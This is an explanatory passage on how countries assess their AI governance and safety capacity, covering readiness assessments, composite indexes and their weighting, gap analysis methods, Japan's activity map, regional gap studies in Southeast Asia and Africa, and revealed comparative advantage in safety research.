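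Rich countries get a different kind of report. The Netherlands was the first European country to finish the assessment. The Dutch research organisation TNO collected data on about a hundred indicators and held two expert workshops in 2024. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025) praises the country's strong legislation and its central register of algorithms, which it credits with strengthening public trust. It adds that the Netherlands is not yet "ready" and that the recommendations stress continuous attention to AI governance. This is good advice, but it is too open-ended for a drafter to set a deadline.

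Readiness assessments can also reveal where data is missing. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country has no final AI strategy, that responsibilities are split between institutions and that nobody represents Cambodia in the bodies that set AI standards. It also found too little data to assess the economic dimension thoroughly. Cambodia's roadmap could therefore start by having the statistics office measure how AI affects jobs and investment.

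The assessors often work closely with the government they assess. Two Dutch ministries commissioned TNO's study. India's technology ministry launched its report jointly with UNESCO in February 2026, and the government's IndiaAI Mission helped carry out the assessment, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The team consulted more than 600 stakeholders, but as in an open consultation, a large number does not make them representative. In El Salvador, UNESCO worked with the national AI agency, and the assessment described the country's legal structures as strong, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

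This closeness helps because officials know where the documents are, and a ministry that helped to write a report is more likely to act on it. But the same ministry may be reluctant to report that its most important law has failed. UNESCO is preparing a synthesis of the completed assessments and plans to refine the method, but it will be judging its own work. An evaluation would be more convincing if outsiders compared countries that finished early with similar countries that had not yet started, and checked whether the first group passed better laws or just published more documents.

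### How a composite index works

Composite indexes, which combine many indicators into one score, usually rank countries, whereas UNESCO does not use its assessments to do so. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) distinguishes indexes of AI development, which generally add up weighted statistics, from indexes of governance and ethics, which are often more qualitative. The AGILE Index combines both types. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators, grouped into 17 dimensions under four pillars: AI development, the environment for governance, governance instruments such as laws, and the effectiveness of governance.

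The first step was to turn facts into scores. A country got 100 points on the AI law indicator if it had a comprehensive national law in force, regardless of how strict the law was. It got 50 if it had a draft law or one that had passed but not yet taken effect, and 0 otherwise. South Korea got 50 because its law was not yet in force.

Statistics such as the number of research papers need a common scale, which is called normalisation. The basic formula is:

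score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the countries are spread around the average. Suppose the average country publishes 40 AI safety papers per million people, with a standard deviation of 20. A country that publishes 60 scores 75. One that publishes 100 would score 125, but the researchers cap scores at 100. If every other country publishes about 20 more papers per million people the next year while the first country stays at 60, its score falls from 75 to about 50. To raise its score, a country therefore has to improve faster than other countries.

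For indicators affected by population or wealth, Zeng and colleagues average two scores, one for the country's total and one for that total relative to the country's size, so that neither large nor small countries have an overwhelming advantage. When a figure is missing but the previous year's is available, they assume that it grew at the average rate for all countries. Otherwise they use the country's score on related indicators, assuming that it does equally well on the missing one.

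Finally, the researchers average the indicators within each dimension, the dimensions within each pillar, and the four pillars. A dimension therefore counts for more if they put it in a pillar with fewer dimensions. The AI development pillar has only three, so each counts for 8.3 percent of the final score. The other fourteen dimensions share 75 percent, or about 5.4 percent each on average.

AGILE also lowers the scores of countries with many recorded AI incidents. Lower-income countries averaged 72 on the governance environment pillar, compared with 71 for high-income countries. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to lower exposure to risk. Some of these countries probably have fewer incidents because they use less AI, but others may have fewer journalists and researchers to record them. A government that sets up a good reporting system could therefore make its country look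 less safe.

### How weights change a ranking

Suppose an index has two components, law and technical capacity. Country P has passed several AI laws but has few people who can test a model. Country Q has fewer laws and better laboratories.

| | Law | Technical capacity | Score with equal weights | Score with 60 percent on technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 80 | 40 | 60 | 56 |
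| Country Q | 50 | 65 | 57.5 | 59 |

P ranks first with equal weights, and Q ranks first if technical capacity counts for 60 percent. The order changes when the weight for technical capacity passes about 54.5 percent. More data would not settle which ranking is right, because choosing the weights is a judgement about what matters. The separate scores for law and technical capacity are more useful for a roadmap than the ranking, because they show that P should hire testers and that Q should look at its laws.

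China overtook the United States for first place in the 2025 AGILE Index. Zeng and colleagues explain that the United States lost points on legislation, mainly because it had repealed a presidential order on safe AI. Five months earlier, the same group had published the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which used different indicators and ranked the United States first with 76.0 points, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. Most of the researchers work at institutes in Beijing, and Chinese public funds paid for the AGILE Index. This is a good reason to check how many points each indicator is worth, though it does not make the rankings wrong.

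Small differences matter even more in the middle of a ranking. In the safety index, the 22 countries from 13th to 34th place are all within eight points of each other. Argentina is 13th, ahead of Italy and Switzerland, although it took part in none of the ten international safety activities that the researchers counted. It probably owes much of its position to its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the researchers listed as a national AI safety institution, citing a government page about new tools for fighting cybercrime. A police unit that uses AI to catch criminals does very different work from an institute that tests AI models. If reclassifying the unit had taken eight points off Argentina's score, the country would have dropped to 34th.

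### Whether anyone enforces the rules

A law that nobody enforces can still earn full marks in an index. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) does more than most indexes to address this problem. Its 68,138 data points, collected with researchers in 135 countries, cover both policy frameworks and evidence that governments had begun to carry them out.

The average country scored about 35 out of 100. Where a framework was active, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall, but in only 45 percent in developing countries. For example, 55 countries had a framework on children's rights in AI, but only 27 showed any sign of implementing it. In developing countries, 78 percent of framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in developed ones. Only 18 percent of countries required the government to disclose its own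 algorithmic systems.

A sincere government can still score low. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, who wrote a foreword to the index, argues that low scores often reflect a lack of money, technical staff and bargaining power. The index also depends on public evidence, so a regulator that does good work but publishes little will look worse than it is.

A country can also show evidence of implementation without enforcing its rules. The index's methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), explains that the scores do not directly measure whether policies achieve their aims. For example, a country might require hospitals to test diagnostic software for bias, appoint a regulator, give it a budget and publish guidance. All of this would be evidence of implementation, even if the regulator never visited a hospital. To find out whether the rule works, drafters would need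 to know how many hospitals the regulator inspected, what it did about those that broke the rule, and whether the software became more accurate for the patients it had been biased against.

Governments can also break their own principles. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy. They deduct points for this, but concede that a country that commits serious violations may still score relatively well.

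UNESCO's questionnaire covers enforcement by having teams report whether anyone has assessed the efficacy of each law. The answer can lead drafters to a useful study, but a country can answer yes even if the study found that the law had no effect. If the answer is no, the roadmap should include an evaluation of that law before any new law on the same subject.

### Whether the country could handle a serious incident

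A country could have an excellent AI law and still not know how to respond to an attack that uses AI. If attackers used a new frontier model on a Friday night to break into software that most of the country's hospitals share, the health ministry would need to know who could reach the model's developer, which technicians were available and whether the hospitals could treat patients using paper records.

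UNESCO's questionnaire has no questions about frontier models or about responding to an AI emergency, and its cybersecurity score comes from Comparitech, a consumer technology website. This is understandable in an AI ethics tool from 2022, but a national roadmap based entirely on it will have a large gap.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* has a pillar for existential safety, which concerns AI risks that threaten humanity as a whole. The government's own planning makes up 60 percent of that pillar, and the researchers marked it as absent in all 40 countries. The other 40 percent comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave to AI companies for their safety strategies. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China had companies with grades. Denmark has no frontier developer, so it would get nothing for that 40 percent even if its emergency plan were excellent.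 Company grades are the wrong measure for a country that mainly uses other countries' models.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a World Internet Conference report co-led by Yi Zeng of the AGILE team, examined 24 countries on 22 indicators, including incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border exercises. About two thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Fewer than 40 percent had them for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, fewer than 30 percent for reporting incidents and near misses, and only about a fifth for controlling how AI systems are deployed and what they have permission to do.

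Even among countries that have begun to govern frontier AI, most would struggle to learn from one another's accidents because they do not reliably record their own. But these results rest on public documents, which can understate or overstate how prepared a country is. A government may keep a good emergency plan secret for security reasons, or publish one that its officials have never practised.

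### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

An index of AI policy leaves out much of what would matter in an emergency, such as spare hospital beds and backup systems. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) includes them, using a method borrowed from research on natural disasters. It is based on the idea that the harm an AI model causes depends on the society as well as on the model. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous in a country where people don't update their software.

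The framework sorts indicators into three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers resources that help immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Gandhi and colleagues chose indicators for two kinds of risk, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and tried them out on Australia using public data.

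Australia ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, but had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. It did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the previous year. Gandhi and colleagues suggested that Australia improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, emergency training and government cybersecurity.

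High rankings can be misleading, as Australia's cybersecurity figures show. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index, which it calls "role-modelling". That year, only 15 percent of Australian government entities met the cybersecurity practices required of them. The Global Index for AI Safety takes its cybersecurity scores from the same index.

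The framework is still a prototype, and some of its data are weak. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, the researchers counted 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Most of these developers are surely not security specialists. The researchers' assessment of Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents includes a grade of B-minus from "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's language model. Many of the health figures date from 2021.

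A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how much capacity is enough. Having 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people might be enough for one attack but far too few for another. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score, and they had no ideal level of resilience or equivalent data from other countries to compare Australia with. They also left out the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, because they thought researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. A roadmap that followed the framework would therefore need a separate way to prepare for that risk.

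Companies, rather than governments, hold some of the necessary capacity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to measure what individual companies contribute to resilience against risks from AI agents, and applies it in a case study. For a country that imports its models, assessing companies may be as important as the national assessment, because the foreign developer may be the only one able to shut down a misused account.

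Drafters can make the framework more useful by combining it with an exercise. The health ministry could rehearse the hospital attack with the cybersecurity agency, two or three hospitals and a model developer, and time each step. If the hospitals can work safely on paper for one day but need three days to restore their records, closing that two-day gap becomes a clear target for the roadmap.

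## Comparing policies and activities to find gaps

Drafters usually do a gap analysis to find missing capabilities that rehearsing a single emergency may not expose. They compare what the country has with a stated benchmark and list what is missing. The benchmark may be an international agreement, a regional roadmap, another country's policies or the government's own goals. The choice matters because drafters will miss any gap the benchmark doesn't cover.

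### The procedure

In the World Bank handbook, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest that the sub-committee in charge work through the strategy one pillar at a time. For each pillar, it looks up the objectives, finds the existing policies that serve them, notes what those policies were meant to do and by when, records what the country has achieved so far, and decides what to add or change.

In one example, a country wants a workforce that is ready for AI. It already has a 2020 policy on technology in education and a digital economy policy, but it ranks 75th on AI higher education, and few of its graduates know data science or software engineering. The sub-committee therefore proposes new university courses and research fellowships, funded jointly by government and companies, and free online training.

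Recording achievements is the most valuable part of this procedure, because it shows that a country can have two policies on a subject and still have a gap. The examples are weaker on safety. One objective is to speed up "responsible AI innovation and adoption" in companies, but the evidence covers credit and venture capital, and the proposed actions are innovation hubs, incentives and research partnerships. Neither the evidence nor the actions would show whether the innovation was responsible.

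The guide also stops too early for a roadmap, because it doesn't explain how to choose which gaps to close. A sub-committee could follow it and find 40 gaps but have money to close only six. A complete gap analysis has five steps: choose a benchmark, list what exists, match it against the benchmark, grade each gap, and rank the gaps.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical country that imports all its frontier models, the roadmap's drafters choose a benchmark for each of five safety functions and grade the gap from 0 to 3. A 0 means the country meets the benchmark, a 1 that it partly meets it, a 2 that it only has something that exists on paper or was built for another purpose, and a 3 that it has nothing. The drafters also rate how much harm the gap could allow, from 1 to 3, and multiply the two numbers.

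| Function | Benchmark | What exists | Gap | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Officials rehearse a plan every year and can reach model developers at any hour | A written plan that nobody has rehearsed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Model testing | A public laboratory tests models before hospitals use them | Nothing | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Incident reporting | Hospitals, banks and utilities report serious AI failures within three days | A hotline for data breaches | 2 | 2 | 4 |
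| Staff skills | Each of five regulators employs two people who can assess a model | Two regulators do | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal liability | People harmed by AI can get compensation without proving negligence | A product liability law that covers some software | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Drafters need to consider cost, time and which actions depend on others before they turn the scores into a schedule. Staff skills rank fourth, but the laboratory cannot open without people who can assess models, so the government has to start recruiting and training early. Emergency response and model testing have the same score, but officials could rehearse an emergency plan next month, while a laboratory might take two years to set up.

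The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If the emergency response benchmark only required a written plan, the country would meet it and the score would fall from 6 to 0. The government would then do nothing to improve the plan, even though it might fail on the first night of an emergency. The same could happen with model testing, the country's widest gap. The loose description of a safety institute that governments agreed on in Seoul includes institutes that only write guidance. If the drafters used that description as their benchmark, the country could close the gap without testing any models.

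### Japan's Activity Map on AI Safety

Drafters can start from an existing list of functions. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AMAIS* (2025), short for "Activity Map on AI Safety", is a discussion paper that lists 15 kinds of activity that serve the goals of safety, inclusivity and innovation. It draws them from two international processes. In the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI and a statement on cooperation in safety science. Ten of the activities come only from Hiroshima, two only from Seoul, and three from both.

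The table groups the activities by theme.

| Theme | Activities on the map |
|---|---|
| Testing and science | Safety evaluation and red-teaming; AI safety science |
| Risk and security | Addressing societal risks; security throughout the AI lifecycle; responsible information sharing |
| Data and content | Content authentication and provenance; data quality; personal data and intellectual property; transparency |
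| Institutions | Establishing governance; policy and governance frameworks; international coordination |
| People and the economy | Human capital and education; inclusive access; opportunities and transformations |

Some categories are very broad. Under societal risks, the institute lists chemical and biological threats, AI agents, profiling and the job market. A country with a good retraining scheme could claim to be active in this category even if it had no defence against biological attacks. Drafters would need to split such categories before grading them.

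The map also has gaps. Of the five functions in the worked example, model testing, incident reporting and staff skills have an obvious place on it. Emergency response appears only as "incident response", one of the terms under information sharing, and legal liability does not appear at all. This is probably because the Hiroshima principles address AI developers, who can test models and report weaknesses but do not run a country's hospitals or write its liability laws. The map is not meant as a complete to-do list, as the Japan AI Safety Institute states that the paper does not indicate what any country should do.

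This kind of map can show strengths as well as gaps. The institute used the map to mark the joint work of the international network of safety institutes, which at the time covered the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. A government could mark its own programmes in the same way. A category with several funded programmes that have published results would suggest a strength, and an empty category a gap. The map would show where the country is active, but not whether it does the work better or more cheaply than others.

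While making the map, the institute found four problems with AI terminology. Each can cause drafters to see a gap where there is none or to miss a real one.

| Problem | The institute's example | What could go wrong in a gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A vague definition | "AI agent" | Two countries seem to have the same rule but apply it to different systems |
| One term with several meanings | "Red teaming" in cybersecurity and in AI safety | Drafters count a rule on testing bank networks as a rule on testing AI models |
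| Several terms with one meaning | "Supervised fine-tuning" and "instruction tuning" | Drafters miss a rule because it uses the other term |
| Similar terms with different meanings | "Misinformation" and "disinformation" | Drafters assume that a law against deliberate falsehoods also covers honest mistakes |

The best protection against being misled by terminology is to compare what each policy requires people to do. Two rules match if both require a developer to let outsiders attack a model before its release, even if they use different terms for it.

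### Crosswalks by language model

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of two policy documents item by item. Making one by hand is slow, so Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), researchers at Japan's institute, tried to automate the work in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. They used the 15 activities on the map as the rows.

They chose ten documents, including the British AI Security Institute's research agenda, South Korea's AI law, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Japan's national status report on AI safety. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities in each document and assigned each activity to a category. Five other language models then compared the British agenda with each of the other nine documents. For every category, each model summarised both documents, described the differences and scored the similarity from 0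 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document had no activity in a category, the score was 0. Each model produced 135 scores.

The models found the most similarity in safety science and international coordination, and little in content authentication, which covers methods such as watermarking. Their results for content authentication also varied widely. Since every model had the same instructions and extracted activities, this variation came from the models themselves. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining the results of several models, because a drafter who uses only one will reproduce its quirks.

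Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs by hand. They compared the British agenda with President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI and with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average, which is a large error on a scale that ends at 5.

The human judges agreed with one another more closely, but judging by their published scores, any two of them still differed by an average of 0.6 points on the Biden order and 1.0 points on the Trump plan. For example, they gave international coordination in the Trump plan scores of 4, 5 and 2. Some of the models' apparent error is therefore ordinary disagreement about what counts as similar.

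The test may still overstate how well the models did. The judges worked from the extracted activities and model-written summaries, so the test would not detect an activity that ChatGPT had missed. Nobody checked the extraction, and one of the published examples looks wrong. ChatGPT put the British institute's hiring of technical experts from AI companies under "Human capital investment and education". The map describes that category as improving digital literacy and education, which hiring specialists doesn't do for the public.

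A low similarity score also does not establish a gap, because it does not show which document lacks the activity or whether that document ought to include it. All three judges gave the British agenda and the Biden order a 0 for inclusive access, but nobody would expect a testing institute's research agenda to contain Britain's policy on access to AI. Drafters would have to compare whole sets of policies to find national gaps.

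Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the system should produce drafts for people to review. A sensible approach would be for several models to fill in the table and an official to check every empty cell against the original documents. The empty cells need the most care because the government may spend money on the gaps they indicate.

### Comparing functions across four countries

Countries can also use different kinds of policy to serve the same purpose. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, written for the United Nations University by Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026), compares China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom on self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. It covers seven components of each country's approach, such as its objectives, binding measures and technical standards. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the work.

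| Country | General approach | Self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| China | Data and cybersecurity laws, sector rules and local pilots | Tests on closed courses and open roads; mandatory data recorders |
| South Korea | Guidelines and voluntary norms that depend on risk, with laws where needed | A dedicated law; a national test site called K-City |
| Singapore | Mostly voluntary frameworks, with targeted laws | Strict testing before deployment; mandatory insurance and data recorders |
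| United Kingdom | Five principles that sector regulators apply | A dedicated law that expects vehicles to be as safe as human drivers |

Singapore and the United Kingdom both have a gap if the benchmark is a single comprehensive AI law, but Singapore does well if the benchmark is independent testing of self-driving cars before they carry passengers. The testing benchmark is better for a safety roadmap because it describes what protects people and leaves each country free to meet it through a law, a licence or a purchasing rule.

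In education, China requires both an AI system and a person to review AI-generated teaching material, while South Korea reclassified its AI textbooks from official textbooks to supplementary material. Both measures reduce the damage a faulty AI lesson can do, but a drafter who searched South Korean law for a review requirement would miss the similarity.

Chin and colleagues recommend that analysts examine how each country interprets ethical terms in its own law and culture before deciding whether two principles match. Analysts can then sort the principles into those that fit together well, those that align in part and those that conflict. This takes local knowledge, and the project had a research lead for each country.

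### Gaps in Southeast Asia

In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) looked for gaps in all 11 countries of Southeast Asia. They drew on six roundtables that the nonprofit AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025, supplemented by official documents and other research up to June 2025.

Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines had published national AI strategies and had adopted, or nearly adopted, broad voluntary rules. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste were further behind. Many governments in Southeast Asia lacked good data, strong cybersecurity, money and trained staff, and in some countries several agencies had overlapping mandates. Gaps in frontier AI policy were more widespread. Only Singapore and Thailand had frameworks for generative AI, and policy makers had hardly begun to consider AI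 agents or catastrophic risks.

Chua and colleagues then took the step missing from the World Bank's guide and ranked the priorities by urgency and importance.

| | High urgency | Moderate urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | A minimum standard for every country; preparation for frontier AI; training experts; compatible rules; a voice in international talks | Plans for catastrophic risks |
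| **Moderate importance** | AI safety research | |

Chua and colleagues considered catastrophic risks less urgent because many governments in the region have more basic problems and experts have not agreed on how to manage such risks. They proposed that a special ASEAN task force handle these risks, which would free national ministries for other work. This is a reasonable way to save scarce staff, provided that someone in each country can act on the task force's warnings. The ranking is a judgement, explained for each item but without scores, so another team could easily arrive at a different order.

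Chua and colleagues also compared their priorities with the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, which came out in March 2025 and which ASEAN had not yet endorsed when they wrote. It has separate recommendations for countries at three levels of readiness ("Advanced", "Promising" and "Emerging") and a self-assessment with 40 criteria. The levels make it a practical benchmark, since Laos can compare itself with what is realistic for Laos rather than with Singapore. But they found nothing in it about managing catastrophic risk, so a government that relied on it alone would probably never discover that it had no plan for such a risk.

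Even careful researchers can struggle to match two documents. Chua and colleagues link the goal of more international representation to the roadmap's pillar on integration and cooperation, but elsewhere they mark the recommendations that serve this goal as absent from the roadmap. Both judgments are defensible, because the roadmap covers cooperation but mostly within the region. A gap analysis should therefore record the reason for each match so that others can check it.

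The choice of benchmark affects how serious a gap seems much more than whether there is one. The roundtables discussed whether to focus on existential risks from AI or on a wider spectrum, so they were likely to reveal a lack of planning for extreme risks. In a poll, close to 70 percent of the participants wanted governments to focus on societal risks, such as misinformation and job losses. If the researchers had used those preferences as their benchmark, catastrophic risk would have looked like a smaller gap, but they would still have found that only two of the 11 countries had a framework for generative AI.

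The format also affected which gaps came up. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own roundtable, while the other eight countries shared three. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some countries received less attention as a result, and that having officials present may have steered the panels towards government policy. A short list of gaps for Laos could mean only that the panel had less time to discuss it.

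### Gaps in Africa

The African findings depend more visibly on the benchmark. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability. The figure comes from the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which several of the same researchers produced. A country counted as active if the index's researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or work by a non-government group.

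This standard is low, yet 30 countries did not meet it. Only Kenya had all three kinds of evidence. It got credit for a framework because a passage in a digital masterplan called for a future AI plan to ensure that AI systems are safe.

The data are also old. The researchers collected them between November 2021 and November 2023, the month the world's first AI safety institute opened. The data therefore exclude South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework, which has a section on safety and security.

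Segun and colleagues report several other figures, which give very different impressions of the same continent.

| Benchmark | African countries that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A cybersecurity or cybercrime law | 39 of 54 | 72% |
| A data protection law | 36 of 54 | 67% |
| Any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability | 11 of 41 | 27% |
| A national policy or law on electronic waste | 11 of 54 | 20% |
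| All three kinds of evidence of AI safety activity | 1 of 41 | 2% |
| A dedicated AI safety institute | 0 of 54 | 0% |

Electronic waste is on the list because Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include environmental harm. Discarded AI hardware adds to the waste that many Africans handle without protection. A benchmark based on the British institute's work would not cover electronic waste.

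The last row needs explaining because Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a talk by Samuel Segun, notes that Kenya joined without having an institute. Counting the network's members can therefore overstate how many countries have an institute.

A government working from the bottom row might build an institute from nothing, while one working from the top rows might amend laws that a regulator already enforces. Segun and colleagues recommend treating those laws as starting points. Some African countries also have computer incident response teams. Adding AI failures to such a team's duties would probably be quicker and cheaper than creating a new body, though the team would still need people who understand AI models.

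The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is another possible benchmark. The eleventh of its 15 action areas concerns technical standards for safety and security. The strategy calls for an annual conference on AI safety and a group of experts on peace and security, and the Union has since appointed advisers. Most of this is work for the Union itself. For national governments, the strategy recommends "innovative and agile" regulation of advanced systems, which is too vague to grade a country against.

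### Policies that exist only on paper

Like the indexes, these comparisons rely heavily on documents, so a policy that exists only on paper can look like a working one. Indonesia's Satu Data initiative was supposed to improve the collection of government data, but Chua and colleagues found that it lost momentum because agencies implemented it unevenly. A simple table would still show that Indonesia had a data policy. In the talk at the University of Cape Town, Segun warned that an unenforced law can create an illusion of protection. This may be worse than an obvious gap, because nobody is trying to fix the problem.

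Drafters can deal with this problem by grading performance as well as paperwork. In the worked example, the emergency plan existed but had not been rehearsed, so it received a gap score of 2 out of 3. Checking performance takes more effort, since someone has to call the incident hotline, for example, to find out whether anyone answers. A government could limit the work by checking performance only for the functions where failure would do the most harm.

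Documents are also better evidence that a programme is missing than that it works. A country with no law, budget or agency for AI testing almost certainly has no national testing programme, but a testing law does not show that any testing happens. A quick review of documents is therefore a good way to find the largest gaps, as long as nobody assumes that the functions the documents cover have no gaps.

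### Benchmarks made for leading AI powers

A benchmark can reflect the priorities of the countries that produced its sources. Japan's map draws on the Hiroshima AI Process, which came from the G7, and the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union signed. None of the declaration's signatories was from Africa or Latin America.

A country may not be able to afford to meet benchmarks drawn from leading AI powers. Chua and colleagues cite a February 2024 British plan to spend £100 million on AI safety research by 2030, and US$37 million allocated to Singapore's institute. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African researchers to run large automated tests of frontier models.

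Comparing policies and activities can also miss harms that matter locally. Segun and colleagues mention that in 2020, Meta's moderation algorithm incorrectly flagged posts 77 percent of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. Tests in English might never have revealed this. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce safety evidence from African contexts, as well as representation in existing forums. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

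However, borrowing has advantages for a small government. Brunei set up a working group in May 2024 and had a draft AI guide by July, largely because it could adapt ASEAN's principles. Some dangers also hardly depend on where a country is. A model that helps criminals break into hospital software is a threat in Nairobi as well as in London, and the hospital in Nairobi may have fewer people to repair the damage. If poorer countries dismissed frontier AI as a rich country's concern, they could be the least prepared for it.

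The best compromise is to borrow the list of functions and decide locally how to carry out each one. The country in the worked example might not need its own laboratory for frontier models. It would still have a gap in model testing, but it could afford to close that gap by using a regional institute's results for general risks such as hacking and paying a small team to test medical models in its own languages and hospitals.

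## Measuring a country's comparative advantage in AI safety

A country that can use other countries' results for some of its safety work still has to choose which work to do itself. Policy advisers often suggest following its "comparative advantage", but many of them use the phrase to mean strength. The term has a narrower meaning in economics, where a country can have a comparative advantage in work it does worse than its partners.

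### Absolute and comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo explained comparative advantage in 1817 using the trade in English cloth and Portuguese wine. The idea also applies to AI safety work such as model evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability studies, which examine how a model works inside. Suppose a researcher in each of two countries can spend a year on either kind of work.

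| | Evaluations in a year | Interpretability studies in a year | Cost of one interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 | 3 | 2 evaluations |
| Country B | 2 | 2 | 1 evaluation |

A has an absolute advantage in both, because its researchers produce more of either. But A's researchers give up two evaluations for each interpretability study they do, while B's give up only one. Economists call this forgone work the opportunity cost. B's is lower, so B has a comparative advantage in interpretability and should specialise in it. A has a comparative advantage in evaluations, because its researchers give up half an interpretability study for each evaluation, while B's give up a whole one.

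Specialising raises the two countries' combined output. If each has ten researchers and splits them evenly between evaluations and interpretability, together they produce 40 evaluations and 25 interpretability studies a year. If B moves all ten to interpretability, while A puts eight on evaluations and two on interpretability, the same 20 researchers produce 48 evaluations and 26 interpretability studies.

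This assumes that researchers can switch fields without retraining, that an evaluation from B is as good as one from A, and that each country can use the other's results. It also requires knowing how much a researcher produces in a year in each country, and governments rarely have such figures. Analysts therefore tend to infer comparative advantage from what countries already produce.

### Revealed comparative advantage

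In 1965 the economist Béla Balassa proposed an index of revealed comparative advantage, which infers a country's specialisation from its exports. For safety research, papers take the place of exports:

index = (country's safety papers ÷ country's AI papers) ÷ (world's safety papers ÷ world's AI papers)

If a country publishes 2,000 AI papers and 80 are about safety, its safety share is 4 percent. If the world's share is 2 percent, the index is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the country's safety share is twice the world's. An index above 1 indicates specialisation. Dividing the country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers gives the same result.

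Specialisation is weaker evidence of comparative advantage in research than in trade. An exporter with high costs will eventually lose customers to a cheaper rival, so a country's exports partly reflect its costs. A research group can keep writing papers as long as someone funds it. A specialisation index of 2 may therefore mean that the country gives up little other work to do safety research, or only that a minister favoured funding it.

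Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, calculated the index using about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, sorted into 150 topics. The United States specialised in a wide range of topics, including language processing and robotics. China specialised mostly in computer vision and classical statistical methods, Japan in robotics and manufacturing, and France in mathematical topics. These profiles are plausible, which suggests that the index works reasonably well for large countries and established fields, but AI safety is a much younger field.

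### Safety papers by country

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project that tracks research in new technologies. It found about 56,000 English-language papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. ETO also counts all AI papers for the same years. By these counts, safety papers made up about 3.1 percent of AI papers worldwide, and the index can be calculated for nine countries.

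| Country | Safety papers | All AI papers | Safety share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 0.5 |
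| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 0.4 |

China publishes more safety papers than any country except the United States, but it publishes so much other AI research that its index is only 0.5. Italy has less than a sixth as many safety papers as China but a higher index. The number of papers matters more to a government looking for research partners, while the index shows where a country concentrates its effort.

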